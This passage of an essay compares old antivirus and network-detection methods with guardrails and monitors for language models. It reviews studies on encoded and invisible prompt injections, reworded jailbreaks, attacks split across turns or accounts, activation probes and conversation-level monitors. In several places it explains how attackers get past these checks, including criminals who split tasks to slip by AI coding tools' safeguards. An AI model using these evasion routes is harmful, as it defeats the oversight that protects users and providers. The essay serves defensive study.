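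Normalisation cut the success of the zero-width attacks by two-thirds and made almost no difference to the others. It added about 5 milliseconds to a process that typically took a second. The last column shows the results when it was combined with removing hidden content and requiring the model to cite a source passage for every sentence. Of the attacks that still got through the defences, 49% were instructions in the ordinary visible text of the page, which decoding doesn't help with because they were never encoded.

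Normalisation can also damage legitimate text. Several Indian scripts and many emoji need zero-width characters to display correctly, so *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) recommends removing only the patterns that hidden messages use. *enclawed* (2026), which describes a security layer for AI assistants, simply removes a fixed set of zero-width and text-direction characters, and does not promise a complete defence. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) suggests keeping both the raw and the normalised text and raising an alert if they differ in suspicious ways. Like the old practice of looking for the decryptor, this treats the disguise itself as evidence.

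### Decoding before inspection

Some disguises change the whole text instead of a few characters. Base64, for example, is a common way to write any data using only letters, digits and a few symbols, and many language models can read it. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail that searches each prompt for Base64, decodes what it finds and labels the result as decoded text. The guardrail then converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and classifies the embedding. Without the decoding step, the classifier tends to label encoded prompts as harmless.

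Like generic decryption, this method decodes before scanning, but the guardrail itself has to recognise the encoding. That can be hard because Base64 works in groups of four characters and "noon" is a valid group, so a strict search would find Base64 in the unencoded lunch message.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of agents that make payments, reports that its input scanner handled homoglyphs, zero-width characters and instructions in several languages without special preparation, but that Base64 and one other common encoding each required an added decoding step. The study did not test encodings nested inside one another. Catching those would require decoding repeatedly until nothing changed and scanning the text after each round. A guardrail maker would have to decide how many rounds to allow, much as antivirus companies had to decide how long to emulate.

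Encoded prompts are also hard to filter because they need not contain their own decryptor. A polymorphic virus carries one because the processor has no built-in way to decrypt the virus. A language model has learned Morse code, Base64 and many other encodings from its training data, so the sender of a message in Morse can leave out the instructions for reading it. The guardrail then has no decryptor to run. It can decode the encodings its developers thought of, but no one has a complete list of those a given model can read. An agent that can run code can also decode anything that a program can. *Reverse CAPTCHA* found that models mostly ignored invisible text until they had tools to decode it.

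A guardrail doesn't need a list if it flags any text that looks encoded, whatever the encoding. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a way to do this that takes very little compute. Language models split text into tokens, which are often whole words in ordinary writing. Encoded text contains few familiar words, so it splits into shorter tokens. The guardrail flags a prompt if its average number of characters per token is below a threshold. This could catch an encoding that nobody has seen before, but it cannot tell a disguised attack from innocent encoded data, which agents that work with software often encounter. It would also miss a code made of ordinary words, like the friends' remark about the weather.

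### Looking inside the model

Generic decryption succeeded by searching memory after the virus had decrypted itself. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while processing text). If the model has decoded an encoded request, its activations may reflect the meaning even though the text does not. Probes add little compute because they reuse activations the model has already computed, and according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), they can often detect a problem earlier than a classifier that reads the text.

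*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on encoded requests for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The researchers trained the probes on ordinary models, then applied them unchanged to versions of the models that had learned to use new ciphers. The probes still separated harmful from harmless exchanges, with an AUROC of 98.85%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful exchange scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing would give 50% and perfect separation 100%.

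This is the best evidence that the antivirus solution carries over, since the probes needed no knowledge of the ciphers. But a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many attacks at the low false alarm rates that guardrails need. In another of the team's experiments, a new training method raised AUROC by less than one percentage point, from 97.40%, but increased the share of harmful exchanges caught at a 1% false alarm rate by 35.55%. A probe's result is also a matter of degree, whereas an antivirus scanner that finds a long, known virus body in memory can be almost certain. And a guardrail from an outside company usually has no access to the model's activations.

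The model may also leave the decoding or encoding to a tool. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a probe that looks for signs that an agent is encoding data to smuggle it out. In tests on 126 scenarios, the probe found almost no such signs when the agent planned to have a tool do the encoding. Attacks scored 0.11 on average, well below the 0.62 for harmless tasks. Treating a low score as the warning still separated the two. But the harmless tasks included requests to compute things, which raise the score. A low score might mean much less across the many innocent tasks that involve no computing.

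### Checking what comes out

A guardrail can also filter the model's output. If the model answers an encoded request in plain language, the filter can check the answer without decoding the request. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) includes a simple check of this type, in which the model itself classifies output as harmful or not. The check is less useful if the output is encoded too.

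A defender can change the output instead of judging it. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026) tests guardrails against messages hidden in a model's replies. One defence removes invisible characters, and another has a small language model reword the reply while keeping its meaning. The study made one cleaned version and four reworded versions of each of 583 texts, and did not keep rewording a text until the hidden message broke. Rewording should destroy a message that depends on exact words or characters. It would not stop the two friends if they had agreed that any cheerful remark about the weather meant lunch at noon, because a faithful rewording would still be a cheerful remark about the weather.

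An agent can read an encoded instruction and follow it, for example by sending an email, without ever writing out the decoded text. The most reliable place to check is therefore the action, because the request has to reach the email program in the usual format whatever the agent read beforehand. A polymorphic virus can be detected at a similar point, since it has to decrypt its code before running it.

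However, some tools, such as command lines, accept disguised commands because the same instruction can be written in several ways. *ClawGuard* (2026), a security system for agents, rewrites each command in a standard form before comparing it with its rules. It also scores how heavily the command was disguised and asks the user to approve any with a medium or high score. This approval step can stop disguised commands that the rules miss, provided that the score detects the disguise and the user doesn't get into the habit of approving everything.

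An agent's action may not reveal an attack even when the action is fully visible. A virus body in memory proves infection because innocent programs don't contain one. But if hidden text in a CV causes a recruiter's agent to invite the candidate to an interview, the invitation looks exactly like one a good candidate would receive. Checking actions works much better when the attacker wants something the task would never require, such as sending every applicant's records to a stranger.

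## What happened when attackers rewrote the attack instead of hiding it?

Rewriting a virus defeated signatures more thoroughly than encrypting it had, because the original code never reappeared for a scanner to find. Antivirus researchers could still detect rewritten viruses, but they had to write separate detection programs for the harder ones. Filters that learn from examples did better when their training included rewritten attacks. Guardrails for language models can recognise attacks in new wordings, which no signature can do, but they often miss attacks that don't resemble their training data.

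### Viruses without a fixed body

A polymorphic virus always decrypts the same body, so a scanner can wait for that body to appear in memory. A metamorphic virus rewrites its own code for new copies, and each copy runs without decryption. Ször and Ferrie point out that a scanner therefore never has a chance to take a snapshot of the virus in a familiar form. In the lunch example, the sender writes "we eat at twelve" on Monday and "the midday meal is at the usual time" on Tuesday. The friend understands both notes without turning them back into "lunch is at noon".

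Some of the simplest metamorphic viruses only changed the order of their routines, the blocks of instructions that each do one job. A virus with *n* routines can arrange them in *n*! ways:

*n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 2 × 1

The BadBoy viruses for DOS had eight routines that could be arranged in 40,320 different orders. Win32/Ghost, which appeared in May 2000, had ten routines and 3,628,800 possible orders.

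Nobody could write 3.6 million signatures, but one was enough because each routine contained the same bytes wherever it stood. A search string taken from inside a routine still matched after the routines were reordered. The number of forms is therefore a poor guide to how hard a virus is to detect, since a scanner needs only one feature that all the forms share.

Win95/Regswap, a virus from December 1998, kept its instructions in order but changed which registers (small storage slots in the processor) they used. A search string could still match it by using wildcards, which match any value, where the registers varied.

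Later viruses left scanners less to match. Win32/Evol, from July 2000, replaced instructions with others that had the same effect and inserted useless ones between them. It also changed the distinctive numbers stored in its code, so a wildcard string based on them found nothing after the third generation. The Win95/Zperm viruses of the same year scattered their instructions and connected them with jumps, which tell the processor to continue somewhere else. A search string describes a run of neighbouring bytes, but these viruses changed both the bytes and which ones were next to each other. Searching memory didn't help either, because Zperm never rebuilt a constant body there.

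### What scanners looked for instead

Even these viruses had to keep something constant in order to work, and researchers looked for that.

| Virus | What changed | What stayed the same | How a scanner could find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win95/Regswap | The registers | The operations and their order | A search string with wildcards |
| Win32/Ghost | The order of the routines | The bytes inside each routine | A search string |
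| Win95/Puron | Useless instructions and jumps between the real ones | The real instructions and their order | Splitting the code into instructions and skipping the useless ones |
| Win32/Evol | The instructions and stored numbers | The values it passed to Windows | Running it in an emulator and checking those values |

According to Ször and Ferrie, perfect detection requires a routine that can recover a virus's essential instructions from any copy. Some products used shortcuts, which often caused too many false alarms. For example, the encrypted form of the Zmist virus made one section of a program at least 32 kilobytes larger in memory than on disk. A scanner could check for that difference, but harmless compressed programs often have it too.

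Detecting a single new virus could also slow a scanner down by 5–15%, even if the virus existed only in researchers' collections. Many products never detected these viruses reliably. Virus Bulletin regularly included a metamorphic DOS virus called ACG in its tests, and most scanners missed it from time to time.

### Can one model cover all disguised code?

Detection routines like these each deal with one virus or one family. In *On the Infeasibility of Modeling Polymorphic Shellcode*, Song, Locasto and colleagues (2007) studied code that attackers send over a network to take control of a running program. They asked whether a defender with unlimited samples could build a set of signatures, or a statistical model, that covered the whole class of such code. The code is usually encrypted, so they concentrated on the decryptor.

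The team first generated 10,000 samples with each of six existing mutation engines and scored how much the decryptors varied, with completely random bytes scoring 1. The engines scored between 0.07 and 0.91, and some left obvious traces, such as the 9-byte string that one of the more inventive engines put in every decryptor. Signatures still worked in 2007 because of traces like this, but the traces differed between engines, so a signature for one engine was no use against another.

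In the second test, the researchers searched without relying on existing engines for any 10-byte string that behaved like a decryptor when run, meaning that it modified memory close to itself. There are 2⁸⁰ possible 10-byte strings, or about 10²⁴, too many to try one by one, so the team used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far. After several weeks it had found about two million working strings and showed no sign of running out. From the third byte onwards, the average value at each position was between 123 and 153, where random bytes would average 127.5, and the values were about as spread out as random ones. A filter that counts how often each byte occurs would have almost no pattern to match.

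Song and colleagues concluded that this class of code was too varied to model and that defenders would do better to model normal traffic. The experiment doesn't fully support this. Two million strings are a tiny sample of 10²⁴, and real decryptors, which are typically 30 to 50 bytes long, have to do more than the 10-byte strings did. The search also used a program that recognised decryptors by running each string in an emulator and checking what happened to memory. The results are therefore good evidence against recognising this code by its bytes, but they don't rule out recognising it by its behaviour. The team also showed that attackers can evade models of normal traffic by padding their code until its byte counts look normal.

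### Learning from rewritten attacks

An analyst writes a signature by deciding what marks an attack. To build a learned filter, developers instead label examples of attacks and harmless inputs, and a training program finds the combination of features that best separates the two groups. If a rewritten attack loses one feature, the filter may still detect it from the others.

Floris, Scano and colleagues (2023), in *ModSec-AdvLearn*, tested this on SQL injection. They started with ModSecurity and 62 rules that experts had written to detect such attacks. Each rule is a search pattern with a weight, and the firewall adds up the weights of the rules that match:

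score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆₂*x*₆₂

Here *xᵢ* is 1 if rule *i* matches the request and 0 otherwise. The firewall blocks a request if its score exceeds a threshold. In the standard rule set, experts set each weight from 2 to 5. The researchers kept the rules but used a training program to set the weights.

The tests used two datasets. One contained synthetic database queries, and the other combined 25,000 attacks with 25,000 harmless requests from real-world traffic. An existing testing tool then rewrote the attacks without changing their effect. It targeted each filter in turn and kept the versions that scored lower. The table shows the share of attacks that each filter caught at a false alarm rate of 1%. For the last row, the training data also included rewritten attacks, which made up half of the attacks in the first dataset and a quarter in the second.

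| Filter | Generated queries: original attacks | Generated queries: rewritten attacks | Real traffic: original attacks | Real traffic: rewritten attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' weights, all rules | 61.0% | 39.1% | 75.7% | 30.9% |
| Experts' weights, best selection of rules | 66.8% | 45.9% | 92.8% | 59.5% |
| Learned weights | 86.8% | 64.0% | 99.4% | 69.9% |
| Learned weights, trained on rewritten attacks | 85.3% | 82.6% | 99.3% | 93.5% |

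Learning the weights helped with both kinds of attack, but rewriting still cut detection by 23 percentage points in one collection and 30 in the other. Training on rewritten attacks reduced these losses to about 3 and 6 points, and detection of the original attacks barely fell.

The rules had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the weights. When the researchers examined one of the filters, they found that rewriting made more than a third of its rules match less often. Other rules were unaffected, and some matched only the rewritten attacks, because the tool's changes happened to trigger them. Training moved weight towards these last two groups, so the filter had partly learned to recognise the rewriting.

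The result is also limited because the same tool, using the same seven kinds of change, produced the rewritten attacks for both training and testing. The experiment therefore didn't test the filter on kinds of rewriting that were absent from its training, and Floris and colleagues acknowledge that new attacks aimed at the filter can still succeed.

### New wordings of a prompt

Rewriting a prompt is much easier than rewriting a virus. Anyone who can write a prompt can reword it, and a language model can produce a hundred versions in a few minutes. David C advises developers to be wary of filters that block known bad phrases, because there are "infinite ways to rephrase an attack".

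A trained guardrail has an advantage over a list of phrases because its developers usually start with a model that has already learned from a large amount of text which words and sentences have similar meanings. Training it to flag "lunch is at noon" may also make it more likely to flag "we eat at twelve".

If a test contains paraphrases of the training examples, a guardrail can do well just by remembering those examples. Shire and Kim (2026) avoided this problem in *PIDS-Bench* by keeping all paraphrases of an example together, either in the training data or in the test. At least one of their detectors still scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real. A perfect detector scores 1.

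Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, found something similar after training a small language model on artificial prompts, most of which combined a task with a document. The classifier caught all 323 test attacks of two types included in its training data. The test attacks used different wordings and documents from the training examples, so a list of the training phrases would have been of little use against them.

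Detectors in both studies also flagged harmless text that looked like an attack. Shire and Kim collected harmless prompts about security and related topics from public sources, and a detector with an F1 score above 0.98 flagged about a third of them. They chose these prompts to provoke false alarms, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. Akhi's classifier flagged about a fifth of the harmless instructions written for a document's human reader, such as a request to correct a due date, and an agent that reads email will see many of these.

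### Attacks from another source

New wordings from the same source are an easier test than attacks that someone else wrote. When Akhi tried the classifier on 60 injections written by people for a public collection, it caught 22%. Two published detectors from ProtectAI caught 42% and 37%. A detector from deepset caught 98%, but its developers had trained it on other examples from the same collection.

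Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured this effect on a larger scale, with 105,000 prompts from 18 collections. The detectors were probes of a language model's activations. When the training and test data both included examples from every collection, as is usual, a probe on one model had an AUROC of 99.6%. When Fomin left out each collection in turn, trained the probe on the rest and tested it on the one left out, AUROC fell to 91.2%. The chance that a random harmless prompt looked more suspicious than a random attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. On three other models, AUROC fell by 8 to 17 percentage points.

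A likely reason is that detectors learn to recognise which collection a prompt came from. Many collections contain only attacks or only harmless text, so a detector can use the collection as a shortcut to the right label. Fomin trained a classifier to identify a prompt's collection, and it was right 96.6% of the time. But removing the identified shortcuts from a detector barely changed its results, so they may not be the whole explanation.

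The same study tested released guardrails on indirect prompt injections, which are hidden in material such as emails and web pages. Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught 37% of them, with a false alarm rate of 0.4%. Fomin's probe caught 53%, with a false alarm rate of 3.7%, even though it wasn't trained on the collection used in the test.

A developer can also use a general-purpose language model as the guardrail by asking it whether a text contains an attack. The result depends heavily on how the developer words the question. Across four wordings, the same model caught between 11% and 93% of the indirect injections. The wording that caught 93% also flagged 19% of the harmless prompts.

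Some detectors may generalise better. *AlignSentinel* (2026) reports that its detector still performed well on a benchmark outside its training data, with five kinds of injection and three language models.

### Paraphrase is cheap for both sides

Writing a metamorphic engine took rare skill. Ször and Ferrie describe how Zmist took a program apart, inserted itself among the instructions and put everything back together so that the program still ran. They write that nobody, including the virus's author, expected this to work. Once someone had written an engine, other virus writers could reuse it, and several viruses shared the one from Zperm. An attacker who rewords prompts can use any capable language model instead of a special engine, so defenders have no such engine to analyze.

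A reworded prompt may not work as well as the original, which would help defenders. A virus does exactly the same thing after one of its instructions is replaced with an equivalent one, but a language model may respond differently to two sentences that mean the same thing. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) tested a guardrail on 1,440 jailbreak prompts reworded to look less like known ones. About 16% got past the first stage, which looks for similar prompts in a database, but only 3.3% also got past the second stage, and 1.4% succeeded against the model. The original prompts had succeeded 4.9% of the time, so the rewording may have removed some of what made them effective.

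Defenders can also generate paraphrases and train on them. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) did this in *Guarding the Meaning* for six guardrail models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe. They first measured how often rewording an answer changed the verdict. Paraphrasing changed it for less than 1% of the answers a model had confidently judged safe. Among answers a model had confidently judged unsafe, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict for 36% to 75%, depending on the model. Rewording was therefore much more likely to get a bad answer through than to block a good one.

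The researchers then trained each model to give all paraphrases of an answer a similar score. Using the average of the existing scores as the target made the models more consistent but less accurate, because it pushed them towards labelling everything safe. A more cautious target avoided this and cut the average rate of changed verdicts by 45% to 81%. Accuracy on a separate safety test rose for five of the six models and stayed about the same for the sixth.

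Some of the benefit carried over to styles that were not in the training data, including legal language and pirate talk. All six models became less likely to change an "unsafe" verdict, but three became more likely to change a "safe" one. Some of the original verdict changes may have been reasonable, because a language model wrote and checked the paraphrases, and it accepted "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a pair even though the second allows authorized people in. The study tested only natural rewording, not attackers who search for a wording that works.

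Adding attack examples to the training data can also make a guardrail block harmless messages. Akhi added just 24 encoded or split-up attacks. Detection of encoded attacks in unfamiliar formats rose from 23% to 96%, but the share of harmless encoded messages that the classifier let through fell from 92% to 9%. The added examples included no harmless text in those forms, so the classifier learned to treat the form itself as an attack.

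Shire and Kim tried the obvious remedy of also adding harmless examples, using prompts that resembled attacks. This almost eliminated false alarms on test prompts they had written in the same way. But most of the problem remained on harmless prompts from public sources, and adding more examples of the same kind did not solve it.

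## What happened when attackers split the attack into pieces?

If an attacker splits an attack into pieces, no single piece contains the pattern that a filter checks for. In 1998, Ptacek and Newsham used this method to get past all four network intrusion detectors they tested. Researchers had a good defence within three years, partly because network traffic carries numbers that show how its pieces fit together. People who misuse language models now split harmful projects into harmless-looking requests, which carry no such numbers. Monitors that read whole conversations or compare accounts catch many of these projects in tests, but with high false alarm rates.

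### How networks cut up messages

Computers send data over a network in packets, small blocks that travel separately and may arrive out of order. Under the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which web servers use, each packet has a sequence number that gives its place in the stream. The receiving computer uses these numbers to put the data back in order, which is called reassembly. Some networks accept only small packets, so under the Internet Protocol (IP) a large packet can be split on the way into several fragments, each labelled with its position in the original.

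When the sender splits the lunch message over two numbered cards, the friend waits for both, puts them in order and reads the message. A filter that checks each card separately misses the phrase. A filter that joins the cards in the order they arrive also misses it if "at noon" arrives first. To find the phrase, the filter has to store the cards, wait for missing ones and sort them, as the friend does.

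A network detector has to reassemble the traffic of every computer it protects, while each of those computers handles only its own. Reassembly is also complicated, and Ptacek and Newsham note that one well-known operating system needed more than 2,000 lines of code to do it for TCP data. If a computer misses a packet, the sender transmits it again, but a detector that only listens has no practical way to request a packet it missed.

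### Insertion, evasion and denial of service

Ptacek and Newsham described three classes of attack on these detectors. In an insertion attack, the detector accepts a packet that the receiving computer rejects. The sender of the lunch message might add a card that says "not", marked so that the friend throws it away. The filter reads "lunch is not at noon", which doesn't match the phrase it searches for, and the friend reads the original message.

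They used "evasion" narrowly, for the reverse case, in which the receiving computer accepts a packet that the detector rejects. If the filter discards a smudged card that says "is" and the friend keeps it, the filter reads "lunch at noon" and again finds no match.

A detector is therefore open to insertion if it is more lenient than the computer it protects, and to evasion if it is stricter. It has to be exactly as strict as that computer, and a network may contain many computers that differ in strictness.

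In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker crashes or overloads the detector. For example, a detector that stores fragments until the rest arrive can run out of memory if they never do. Detectors that only monitor traffic "fail open", which means that when they stop working, traffic continues uninspected. A good firewall fails closed and blocks everything. In 2026 the antivirus company ESET reported a counterpart for AI: malware containing decoy text meant to make an AI code scanner stop inspecting the file before reaching the malicious part. ESET advises users of such scanners to run further checks when the scanner returns no answer, which amounts to failing closed.

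Limited memory also prevents a detector from tracking idle connections forever, so an attacker who waits long enough between packets can continue after the detector has discarded the beginning of the attack. Ptacek and Newsham named this the "Sneakers" attack, after a film in which a burglar beats an alarm system in a similar way.

### Four detectors and one attack

Ptacek and Newsham tested RealSecure, NetRanger, SessionWall-3 and Network Flight Recorder (NFR), a monitoring engine that customers could turn into a detector. They repeatedly sent the same well-known attack on a web server, changing only how the packets carried it. All four products recognised the attack when it arrived in one piece. In most tests, a program on the target computer recorded what got through, so the researchers could tell whether a detector should have raised an alarm.

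None of the four systems detected the attack in fragmented packets, even when the fragments arrived complete and in order. NFR could reassemble fragments, but it failed to find patterns in the TCP data they carried. When a single TCP packet arrived out of order, which happens in ordinary traffic, only NFR raised an alarm.

RealSecure and NFR also accepted all three kinds of invalid packet in the insertion tests. SessionWall-3 correctly rejected them, but Ptacek and Newsham warned that attackers might be able to exploit its strictness. The researchers had only limited access to NetRanger and couldn't run every test on it.

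Many of these failures were ordinary programming faults. Ptacek and Newsham thought some of them so basic that the makers could hardly have tested their products in depth. The results are therefore a poor guide to how well a carefully built detector would have done.

### What a listener cannot know

Better programming could not fix every problem. Two fragments can contain different data where they overlap, and in practice the standard did not determine which data a computer kept. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data, while Linux and several other systems sometimes replaced it with the newer. The same fragments could therefore produce a harmless message on one computer and an attack on another.

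Even a detector that records which operating system each computer runs could not always predict what that computer will read. A computer that is short of memory discards packets that it would normally accept. Routers can pass each packet on only a limited number of times, so a packet that the detector sees may expire before it reaches its destination. The detector would also need to know the receiver's current condition and the route to it, and neither is in the traffic.

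In the terms used earlier, *F* and *I* interpret the same *x* differently, and *F* cannot detect the difference. The detector can still report that the traffic looks strange. Ptacek and Newsham considered such an alarm better than nothing, but pointed out that it reveals little about what the attacker is doing.

### Removing the ambiguity

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a normaliser, a device that rewrites incoming traffic before it reaches the detector or the receiving computer. If two packets contain conflicting data, for example, the normaliser can copy the data from the first over the data in the second. Only one version is left, so the detector does not have to guess which one the receiver would have used. They did not think alarms about strange traffic would solve the problem, because real networks carry a noticeable amount of very odd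 but harmless traffic.

To find the ambiguities, the researchers went field by field through the packet header, the part that holds a packet's labels. For each field they considered its possible values, how an attacker might use them and what a normaliser could do about it. This produced more than 70 normalisations. Many dealt with attacks that seemed very unlikely, but Handley and colleagues recommended normalising everything that could be normalised correctly, because this might also stop attacks nobody had thought of, which a signature can't do.

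Their test program, norm, processed 100,000 packets a second in a test that copied them from memory to memory, without a real network. From this the researchers estimated that a version built into an operating system's kernel could keep up with a 100-megabit link in both directions on an ordinary PC, with some capacity left to handle an attack.

The normaliser needs memory for the same reason a detector does, and an attacker can try to fill that memory. Because the normaliser sits in the path of the traffic, it can fail closed and drop connections that seem to be making no progress. Handley and colleagues warned that attackers might use this behaviour to make it cut off legitimate users.

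Some normalisations also disrupt legitimate traffic. For example, a normaliser can raise the limit on how far a packet travels so that it is sure to arrive, but this breaks traceroute, a diagnostic tool that relies on packets expiring. Each site has to decide whether the extra protection is worth the disruption.

Handley and colleagues limited their work to the network layers that deliver data, because no normaliser could know how every application would interpret the contents. Web application firewalls do inspect the contents, and they later had the same problem. A firewall and the application it protected could interpret the same data differently, which is known as a parsing discrepancy.

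### Harmless requests that add up

An agent can receive the pieces of an attack over several turns, in different documents or tool results, or through notes it saved in an earlier session. An attacker can also spread the pieces over several accounts so that no single conversation contains them all. In a Cisco test of 15 commercial models, single-prompt attacks succeeded 2.2% to 64.9% of the time, depending on the model, while attacks over several turns succeeded 7.9% to 88.3% of the time (SiliconANGLE, *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe*, 2026).

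Criminals already split risky work over several sessions and files to get past AI models' safeguards. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, which analyses records of prompts that criminals had typed into AI coding tools, found that this was one of a few simple methods that worked. Some users also stored advance approval for their actions in the agent's memory files. Talos found no sophisticated encoding.

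*Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the clearest example, a toolkit called Hephaestus. It had more than a dozen agents in different roles, none of which had the full objective. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers had exposed the material online by accident, so the evidence probably overrepresents careless criminals. More careful attackers may use subtler methods, which these attackers evidently didn't need.

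Sometimes the pieces are ordinary requests. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites fraudsters who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. They asked for help with cover letters and interview questions, as many honest applicants do.

In network traffic, half an attack string does nothing until the receiving computer joins it to the other half. A request for a cover letter is complete in itself and nearly always innocent, so a filter can read it correctly and still let it through. Packets carry labels identifying their connection and their place in it, and a written standard specifies how the receiver joins them, but nothing marks a cover letter and an interview answer as parts of one fraud.

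Whether a guardrail can read all the pieces also depends on where they are combined. A fraudster can combine the answers on a computer that the model's provider never sees. But if the pieces are in documents that one agent reads, they end up in the text that the model processes, and a guardrail can read the same text. This gives it an advantage over a network detector, because it doesn't have to guess which pieces arrived. It still can't look up how the model will combine them, whereas a network detector could look up whether an operating system keeps the old or new data when pieces overlap.

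### Monitors that read the whole conversation

The simplest way to catch a split attack is to judge the conversation as a whole. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested this in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) on about 6,200 agent transcripts. In 582 of them, a user reaches a harmful goal through three to thirteen requests (median seven). In others, a tool result contains a prompt injection, and the agent either follows or ignores the injection.

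The researchers measured whether and when each monitor raised an alarm. An alarm counted as on time if it came after the agent's first harmful step and no later than the action that achieved the attacker's goal. In one example, an agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 and sends stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 25 could prevent the theft, but one at message 71 would be too late.

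The table shows results for four monitors that used the same language model. For each figure, the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best result with a false alarm rate of at most 10%.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Split tasks caught | Split tasks caught on time | Injections caught | Injections caught on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 81.5% | 62.4% |
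| The whole conversation | The purpose of the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% | None within the limit | None within the limit |
| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Passages extracted from the conversation | The extracted passages | 93.2% | 49.5% | 99.5% | 90.0% |

A monitor that read only the latest message caught 78% of split tasks, and one that read the whole conversation caught about 95%. The 78% is surprisingly high, probably because the agents in these transcripts often did something visibly harmful before the final step. The latest-message monitor would have less to detect in attacks made up entirely of ordinary requests.

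The monitor that judged the purpose of the tasks failed on prompt injection, with a false alarm rate of at least 63% at every threshold. The harmless transcripts in that test contained the same injected text as the harmful ones and differed only in that the agent ignored it, so a monitor has to check what the agent did to tell them apart.

Even the best monitors timed their alarms poorly on split tasks. Most of the badly timed alarms came too early, often during preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early alarm can mean that the monitor is reacting to the tone of the conversation. Pramod and colleagues tested this with versions of the transcripts in which the agent refused to take the first harmful step. On most models, the monitors that judged actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts.

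The timing figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts they used for the test. Choosing them on separate data lowered the results for split tasks by about 12 percentage points on average. A false alarm rate of 10% is also far too high for a guardrail that blocks conversations automatically. In addition, a language model wrote the transcripts, with no attacker trying to avoid the monitors.

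### Monitors that remember users

A monitor limited to one conversation can't connect the pieces of an attack if the user starts a new conversation for each one. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore tested a monitor that keeps a record of each user. They first had Meta's Llama Guard 3 classify single requests. Its AUROC was 60% on pieces of harmful biology questions, close to the 50% of random guessing, and 71% on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 76% and 89%.

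The simplest way to add memory is to keep a user's most recent requests and judge them together. This fails if the user sends enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out, much as a network detector fails if the attacker waits until it has discarded the earlier traffic. The researchers' monitor keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old they are, and a language model judges whether they form a pattern. Keeping the right requests helps little if the judge can't connect them. The monitor raised AUROC from 71% to 86% with a larger model as the judge, but only from 76% to 79% with the trained Llama Guard.

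When attackers mixed in many harmless requests, the monitor could catch them only by wrongly flagging many more innocent users. Brown and colleagues also assumed that the provider can trace all of a person's requests to one account. An account is the closest thing requests have to the label on a network connection, but an attacker can open several accounts.

### Monitors that link accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) addresses attacks spread across several accounts. It cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty targets around the world. Separate software split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic uncovered the operation by combining evidence from different sessions.

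A monitor that has to do this while the attack is under way can't try every combination. The number of ways to choose *k* requests from *n* is:

*n*! / (*k*! (*n* − *k*)!)

A service that receives 1,000,000 requests a day has about 500 billion possible pairs of requests and about 2 × 10³⁸ possible sets of seven, the median number of requests in the tests by Pramod and colleagues. A network detector doesn't have to search through combinations of packets because their labels show which ones to join.

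Brown, Bhargav and colleagues replace the missing labels with similarity. Their monitor handles each request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and scores how suspicious they are.
2. The system converts the text into an embedding and compares it with the centres of existing groups of similar conversations, which may come from any account. It adds the conversation to the closest group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
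3. Each group keeps a record of its most suspicious conversations. The system asks for a further check if the new request looks fairly suspicious in itself, or if the group has built up enough evidence from different sessions.
4. A language model then reads the most suspicious conversations in the group together and decides whether to refuse the request.

Few requests reach the last step, so the system adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

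The researchers tested the new monitor on simulated traffic that mixed harmless work with hacking exercises split across separate conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new monitor caught 65.8% of attacks and wrongly refused requests in 1.47% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor with the same false alarm rate caught 55%. To catch 85%, the new monitor needed a false alarm rate of 4.3% and the standard one needed 9%.

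Linking accounts therefore helps, but not nearly as much as reassembly helped network detectors. At a false alarm rate of 1.47%, false alarms would still far outnumber real ones on a busy service, where attacks are much rarer than in the test. The new monitor's advantage also shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew. The method depends on the pieces resembling one another, so it might never group pieces as different as a cover letter and an interview answer.

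Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings then spent two months attacking successive versions of it. They found that varying the wording of an attack's pieces could scatter them across neighbouring groups, and that doubtful conversations stayed in the record too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to reduce both problems, though they say a determined attacker can still hide some of the evidence.

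In testing, the monitor was also useful against ordinary jailbreaks, which it was not designed to catch. Testers tended to reuse variations of the same jailbreak, even after switching accounts, and the monitor flagged their requests more often as the variations accumulated.

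## Why did web application firewalls keep missing known attacks?

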